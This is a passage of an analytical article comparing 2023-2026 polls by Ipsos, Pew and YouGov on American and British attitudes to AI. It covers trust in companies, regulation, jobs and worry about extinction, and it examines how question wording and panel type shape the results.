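| Standards and tests to help ensure AI is safe, secure and trustworthy | 76% | 12% |
| Standards for detecting AI content and authenticating official content | 73% | 12% |
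| Data privacy legislation | 73% | 13% |
| Guidance to prevent discrimination by algorithms | 71% | 13% |
| Work with other countries on safe AI | 71% | 15% |
| Strategies to reduce harm and increase benefits for workers | 69% | 13% |
| Best practices for AI in criminal justice | 60% | 21% |
| Responsible use of AI in healthcare | 59% | 23% |
| Easier immigration for people with AI expertise | 54% | 28% |
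| More federal funding for AI research | 48% | 36% |

Ipsos published the results under the title *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*. More than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported four of the items, including the safety standards. The main exception was research funding, which 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported. The poll is good evidence that the order's aims were popular, but it did not measure support for the order itself, because the question called the items "proposed policy initiatives" and mentioned neither Biden nor an executive order. Republicans who liked the safety standards might have answered differently if they had known the standards were Biden's. Some of the wording was also flattering. For example, Ipsos described the privacy law as "bipartisan" and as protecting "all Americans, especially kids".

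### Trust in AI companies in June and July

On 26 July, Ipsos reported that Americans were divided on whether to trust tech companies with AI, with 48% trusting them to keep their commitments and 42% not. This result came from the opt-in poll of 24 July. On 27 July, Ipsos reported that 83% did not trust the companies developing AI, a result from the random-sample poll of 16–18 June. Anyone who put the two results in order of fieldwork would conclude that trust had more than tripled in five weeks.

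| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Who respondents were to trust | "The companies developing AI systems" | Tech companies |
| What to trust them with | Developing AI responsibly | Upholding their commitment to develop AI responsibly |
| Answers | Trust or do not trust | Agree or disagree |
| Sample | 1,023 adults, random-sample panel | 1,000 adults, opt-in panel |
| Trust | 15% | 48% |
| Do not trust | 83% | 42% |

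Each change in the question could have raised trust. "Tech companies" include the makers of phones and search engines that people use every day. In the April poll, Ipsos found that 58% of Americans had a favorable opinion of technology companies, compared with 39% for AI. Keeping a specific promise is a narrower test than behaving responsibly in general. People who find a question difficult also tend to agree with the statement they are given, which is less of a problem when the answers are "trust" and "do not trust".

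The July poll was mostly about voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made at the White House three days earlier. Ipsos asked whether people supported commitments to test systems for security, let users know when AI had created something, and research the risks to society. Support for each ranged from 70% to 77%. Only 32% of respondents were familiar with the news, so many of them learned from the poll that the companies had promised these things. The trust question refers to the companies' "commitment", so Ipsos almost certainly asked it after describing the commitments. Ipsos could not have mentioned them in June, because the companies had not yet made them.

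The sample changed as well, but AI chat users explain little of the gap between the June and July results. People who had used an AI chat program in the past month made up 15% of the weighted July sample, and 67% of them trusted the companies. Since overall trust was 48%, trust among everyone else was about 45%, still three times the June result. (Ipsos lists the 15% as its first finding, but it was probably a target set in advance, because Ipsos weighted the sample on AI chat use with data from KnowledgePanel.) Opt-in respondents may also differ from other people in ways that neither AI use nor demographics capture. In Pew's test, opt-in samples were wrong by about 6 points on average, far less than the 33-point gap here, though that test covered facts and not opinions.

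The wording and the information about the commitments therefore probably produced much of the gap, but there is no way to calculate how much. Some people may also have changed their minds after the White House announcement. Ipsos changed everything at once. To separate the causes, it would have had to put both versions of the question to random halves of both panels at the same time, with and without the material on the commitments. In August, Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* concluded that Americans did not trust companies to develop AI responsibly. That fits the June poll, but the article did not explain why the July poll had found more trust than distrust.

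### Did opinion change during 2023?

In its July release, Ipsos reported that 51% of Americans expected AI to fundamentally change society over the next few years, "a 15-point rise" since April, when the figure was 36%. The August article repeated that more people now held this view. Chance cannot explain the difference. The April poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and the wider of the two ranges that Ipsos gave for July was 5.3 points. Treating the July range as if it were a margin of error, the two combine as follows:

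√(3.3² + 5.3²) = 6.2 percentage points

A 15-point difference is more than twice that, but this calculation only rules out luck in the selection of respondents. The April figure came from the random-sample panel and the July figure from an opt-in sample, which the July release does not mention when it compares them. People who sign up for online surveys might already have been more inclined to expect great changes from AI, in which case the figure would have gone up even if nobody had changed their mind.

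The late June poll offers a partial check because it also used an opt-in sample. In a forced choice, 57% said AI would "dramatically change American society" and 43% said it would be one type of technology among many. Among people in the other two polls who chose one of the two main answers, the share expecting fundamental change was 40% in April and 55% in July. The opt-in polls show no rise between late June and late July, and the whole increase came between the random-sample poll and the first opt-in poll. This pattern fits either a difference between the panels or a real change in opinion in May and early June, though the use of "dramatically" rather than "fundamentally" may also have affected the June result. Ipsos could have settled the matter by repeating the question on KnowledgePanel in July.

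In December, by contrast, Ipsos said that some of Americans' concerns about AI were "waning". It reported that people had become less nervous and more excited about AI, more trusting of companies that use it, and more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks. The new figures came from the Consumer Tracker of 5–6 December and the old ones from the American part of the 31-country survey. Both were mainly online polls without random samples, but their samples were different. The 31-country survey left out people aged 75 and over, for instance, while the Tracker has no upper age limit.

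Chance alone could explain the drop in nervousness behind this claim. The share of Americans who said products and services using AI made them nervous was 63% in the 31-country survey and 59% in December, when it was still higher than the share who were excited (39%). Two opt-in polls of about 1,000 people can differ by about five points by chance, even on the narrower ranges that Ipsos publishes. The Tracker's results also vary between waves. In the fourteen waves from May to December listed by Ipsos, the share familiar with AI moved between 64% and 73% with no clear trend, and it once rose seven points in two weeks. Pew Research Center (2023) avoided these problems by repeating its questions on the same random-sample panel.

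Ipsos' 31-country survey also seems to have been its only opt-in poll on AI in Britain that year. It interviewed 1,002 British adults online between 26 May and 9 June, and 65% said AI products and services made them nervous. Americans answered the same question in the same survey, so this is a fairer comparison between the two countries than the matching 64% on jobs. The two-point difference is small enough to be chance.

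## How the results compare with Pew and YouGov

Pew Research Center polls Americans through its American Trends Panel, which is recruited by random sampling. YouGov, a British polling company, draws its samples from an opt-in panel and weights them by traits such as age, education and past vote. Ipsos runs both kinds of poll, so Pew's results are the natural check on Ipsos's random-sample polls and YouGov's results are the natural check on Ipsos's opt-in polls.

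### Use of ChatGPT

From 17 to 23 July 2023, Pew surveyed 5,057 American adults. It put the question "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" only to people who had heard at least a little about the program, and 24% of them said yes. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023), 3,813 respondents had heard of it, so the share among all adults was:

0.24 × 3,813 / 5,057 = 0.18, or 18%

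These counts are unweighted, but Pew's own figure for all adults is also 18% (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

In April, Ipsos had found that 16% of Americans had ever used generative AI and that 20% had used an AI chat program in the past month. Pew's result makes the 20% look even less plausible as a measure of the use of tools like ChatGPT. If only 18% had ever tried ChatGPT, the best-known of these tools, by July, 20% can hardly have used such tools in a single month that spring. The 21% that Ipsos found in June for the last six months is more plausible, because ChatGPT was less than eight months old in July, so "ever" and "in the last six months" covered almost the same period. The three-point difference between the Pew and June Ipsos figures could be due to chance or to people who had used only a different program.

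### General concern

Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in a survey of 11,201 adults from 31 July to 6 August 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). The share who felt both equally fell by ten points, and the share who were more excited fell by five.

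Pew's two readings, from the same panel, are much better evidence of a change in opinion than the 15-point rise that Ipsos reported in July, which came from comparing a random-sample panel with an opt-in sample. If Pew's panel always overstates concern by four points, both readings are four points too high, but the difference between them is right. If the second reading had come from a panel that overstated concern by ten points, six points of the apparent rise would be false. The two readings leave little doubt that opinion changed, but they cannot show when in those eight months it did.

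Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little, so the overall rise was also not just a result of more people hearing about AI. Those who had heard a lot were less concerned (47% against 58%), so growth in that group should have lowered the total slightly.

### Trust and regulation

Pew surveyed 5,101 adults from 15 to 21 May for *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023). Tech Brew's *Americans think AI is bad news for data privacy* (2023) reported that 70% of those who had heard of AI had little or no trust that companies would make "responsible decisions" about using it in their products. In Ipsos's April poll, a similar share, 75%, had little or no trust in the companies developing AI. The two figures are not fully comparable, because companies that use AI in their products include banks and supermarkets.

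British opinion was similar. In May, 66% of Britons had little or no confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 68% had little or no confidence that current and future governments could regulate it effectively, according to YouGov's *Six in ten expect more jobs will be lost to robotics*. At the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit in early November, only 18% had confidence in the companies and 14% in governments, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

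These British results help explain Ipsos's July poll, in which 48% of Americans trusted tech companies to keep their commitments on AI. That poll used an opt-in sample, but so did YouGov, which found very little trust. Opt-in respondents, at least in Britain, are evidently not trusting by nature. This makes it more likely that the American result came from the wording and the description of the commitments.

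On regulation, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT which worried them more as chatbots spread. In July, 67% chose the government not going "far enough regulating their use" and 31% chose it going too far. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023) reports that both parties leaned the same way. In Ipsos's April poll, 75% called unchecked development the bigger risk and 21% chose government regulation. Pew's question is fairer because its two answers mirror each other, while Ipsos's were slanted. Ipsos's wording may have added a few points, but it did not create the majority.

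### A poll for an advocacy group

From 18 to 21 July, YouGov surveyed 1,001 registered American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a new group that wants AI development to slow down. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate themselves. In the same poll, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 14% opposed one and 30% were unsure.

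The 82% in YouGov's poll had agreed with the statement that tech company executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024. Three days after YouGov finished, 48% of respondents in Ipsos's poll agreed with a statement that they trusted tech companies to keep their commitment. A person can hold both views, for instance by expecting companies to keep a specific promise but still wanting outside rules. But a tendency to agree with any statement would also inflate distrust in YouGov's poll and trust in Ipsos's.

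A sponsor decides what a poll asks and which results to publicize, so using a reputable pollster is only a partial safeguard. AIPI's poll also gave people brief arguments and then asked whether government or industry should regulate AI, and 57% preferred government and 18% industry. A month earlier, Ipsos had asked people which future they wanted, and 57% chose the one in which companies monitor AI and 43% the one in which government does, so someone could have quoted a majority for either side.

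AIPI did not get the strongest result on every question, however. Its poll found 56% support for a federal agency, below the 69% who backed an oversight body in Ipsos's April Tracker. AIPI's announcement, published by the Benton Institute as *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), also mixed figures from two different questions. It contrasted the 72% of voters who wanted to slow AI down with "just 8%" who wanted to speed it up. AI Impacts lists 12% for faster development on the question that produced the 72% figure. The 8% comes from a question on which 82% wanted to go "slowly and deliberately".

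### Jobs

In May 2023, after reports that the telecoms company BT would cut up to 55,000 jobs, YouGov asked Britons about automation. It found that 64% thought "more jobs will be lost to automation by robotics/AI than will be created", 7% thought more would be created, 12% expected about the same number and 17% were unsure.

YouGov's results are hard to reconcile with Ipsos's June survey, in which 12% of Britons agreed that AI would create "far more" jobs than it eliminates and 55% disagreed. The 55% should have included everyone who expected a net loss or no change, but those two groups add up to 76% in YouGov's poll. More people also agreed with Ipsos's strong claim than chose YouGov's milder one. This is probably because Ipsos asked people to react to a single statement, while YouGov listed the possible outcomes. The BT news and the mention of robotics may also have made YouGov's respondents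 more pessimistic. YouGov's poll still gives the better estimate of how many Britons expected a net loss of jobs, because Ipsos never asked that.

The same thing happened in the United States. In early June, YouGov asked 2,000 Americans how AI would affect the number of jobs. According to AI Impacts, 54% expected a decrease, 14% no effect and 12% an increase. Only 26% expected no net loss, whereas 39% had agreed in Ipsos's April Tracker that new jobs would make up for lost ones. Americans were somewhat less pessimistic than Britons in YouGov's polling, but the difference was far smaller than in Ipsos's, where the figures were 39% for Americans and 12% for Britons.

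All three pollsters found that people worried less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. Only 14% of British workers told YouGov they were worried about AI's effect on their current job. Even among workers who expected a net loss of jobs, 65% were not worried about their own career. In Pew's July survey, 19% of American workers who had heard of ChatGPT expected chatbots to have a major impact on their own job within 20 years. Among everyone who had heard of it, 56% expected a major impact on software engineers and 52% on journalists, which is consistent with the lower figure because most people work in neither occupation.

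### Three ways of asking about extinction

Pollsters asked how worried people were about AI causing human extinction, how likely they thought it was, and whether preventing it should be a priority.

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%, the same as Ipsos found in June. But YouGov had first asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and quoted a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism, it repeated the question with 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April, without that lead-in, and let them answer that AI could not end humanity. Ten percent chose that answer, and 46% were again concerned.

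The earlier questions therefore did not cause the level of worry, but naming a threat does seem to increase worry about it. In the second poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes.

The answer scale also matters. AIPI announced that 76% of voters *believed* AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, but the question was about concern. According to AI Impacts, 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. The only other option was "not at all", so anyone slightly concerned had to choose "somewhat". On YouGov's own scale, that person could have chosen "not very concerned".

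Answers about likelihood depend even more on how the question is asked. In YouGov's second April poll, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 19% of Britons in Ipsos's September survey thought extinction from AI likely. The gap may partly reflect a difference between the countries, but the American respondents had also just answered questions about humanity's chances over periods of up to a million years. A quarter of them thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, so some must have used "somewhat likely" loosely.

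The figures are lower when the question sets a deadline. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 Americans in April and estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Results also differ among polls that ask for a number. According to AI Impacts, the median answer was 15% by 2100 in a Rethink Priorities survey in June, but 1% within a hundred years in a March poll by the research company Public First, which offered six options, several of them very low.

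In Britain, YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share who picked robots or AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). Nuclear war was far ahead, at 55%. The question measures how AI ranks against other threats, so a person could pick it and still think extinction very unlikely.

YouGov and AIPI both asked whether people agreed with the scientists' one-sentence statement of 30 May, which names extinction from AI as one global priority among others. In YouGov's own survey of 2,000 people in early June, 55% agreed and 18% disagreed. In the AIPI poll six weeks later, 70% agreed and 11% disagreed. The AIPI poll covered only registered voters, and opinion may have shifted, but its many questions about dangers could also have made respondents more anxious. Ipsos's June figure of 57%, for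 a "top global priority", is close to YouGov's 55%.

A high score for priority means less when people also want to prepare for many other threats. In Britain, YouGov found that 64% wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year. Support was about the same for meteorites (62%) and much higher for nuclear threats (88%) and pandemics (87%).

In the autumn, 50% of Britons told YouGov that when they thought about AI, they thought first of its everyday effects on things like jobs and society, while 18% thought first of the risk to humanity's survival.

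### Where the results agree and differ

| Subject | Ipsos, 2023 | Pew or YouGov, 2023 | Main difference between the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI tools, US | 16% ever (April); 21% in six months (June) | Pew: 18% ever (July) | Pew named only ChatGPT |
| Little or no trust in companies, US | 75% (April) | Pew: 70% (May) | Developing AI or using it in products |
| Too little regulation the bigger concern, US | 75% (April) | Pew: 67% (July) | Ipsos's answers were slanted |
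| Effect on number of jobs, Britain | 12% "far more" created, 55% disagree (June) | YouGov: 7% more created, 64% more lost (May) | One statement or a list of outcomes |
| Worry about extinction, US | 46% (June) | YouGov: 46% (April) | "Worried" or "concerned" |
| Extinction likely | 19%, Britain (September) | YouGov: 44%, US (April) | Country, scale and earlier questions |
| Extinction a priority, US | 57% (June) | YouGov: 55% (June) | "Top" priority or one alongside others |

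The closest matches are between polls with the same type of panel. Ipsos's random-sample results on use and trust are near Pew's, and its opt-in results on extinction are near YouGov's. Similar panels can share the same errors, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between different types of panel would be. Differences in wording can explain most of the large gaps, but on the likelihood of extinction, the effects of wording and nationality cannot be separated.

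### The latest readings

Concern in the United States has stayed near its 2023 level. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited as 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. If Americans' concerns were waning in December 2023, as Ipsos reported, the change was too small or too brief to appear in Pew's figures. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

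Pew found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT by February 2026. In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. In 2024, distrust of government regulation was higher among Republicans (70%) than Democrats (54%), as in Ipsos's June 2023 poll, but in 2026 it was higher among Democrats (74%) than Republicans (61%). Republicans had won back the presidency in between, so these answers probably depend a good deal on who is in office.

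Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In YouGov's survey of 1,099 American citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, ten points more than in June 2023. Pew asked about the next 20 years and found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, about the same as YouGov's figure three years earlier.

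The share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing human extinction fell from 43% in November 2023 to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs for the later figure. It rose to 45% by spring 2026, according to YouGov. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reported that 53% of 1,770 adults in an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central (2025), so at least 14% must have called both outcomes likely.

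Worry about extinction has also become politically divided. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious that month. In Ipsos's April 2023 poll, however, Republicans had a less favorable opinion of AI than Democrats did.
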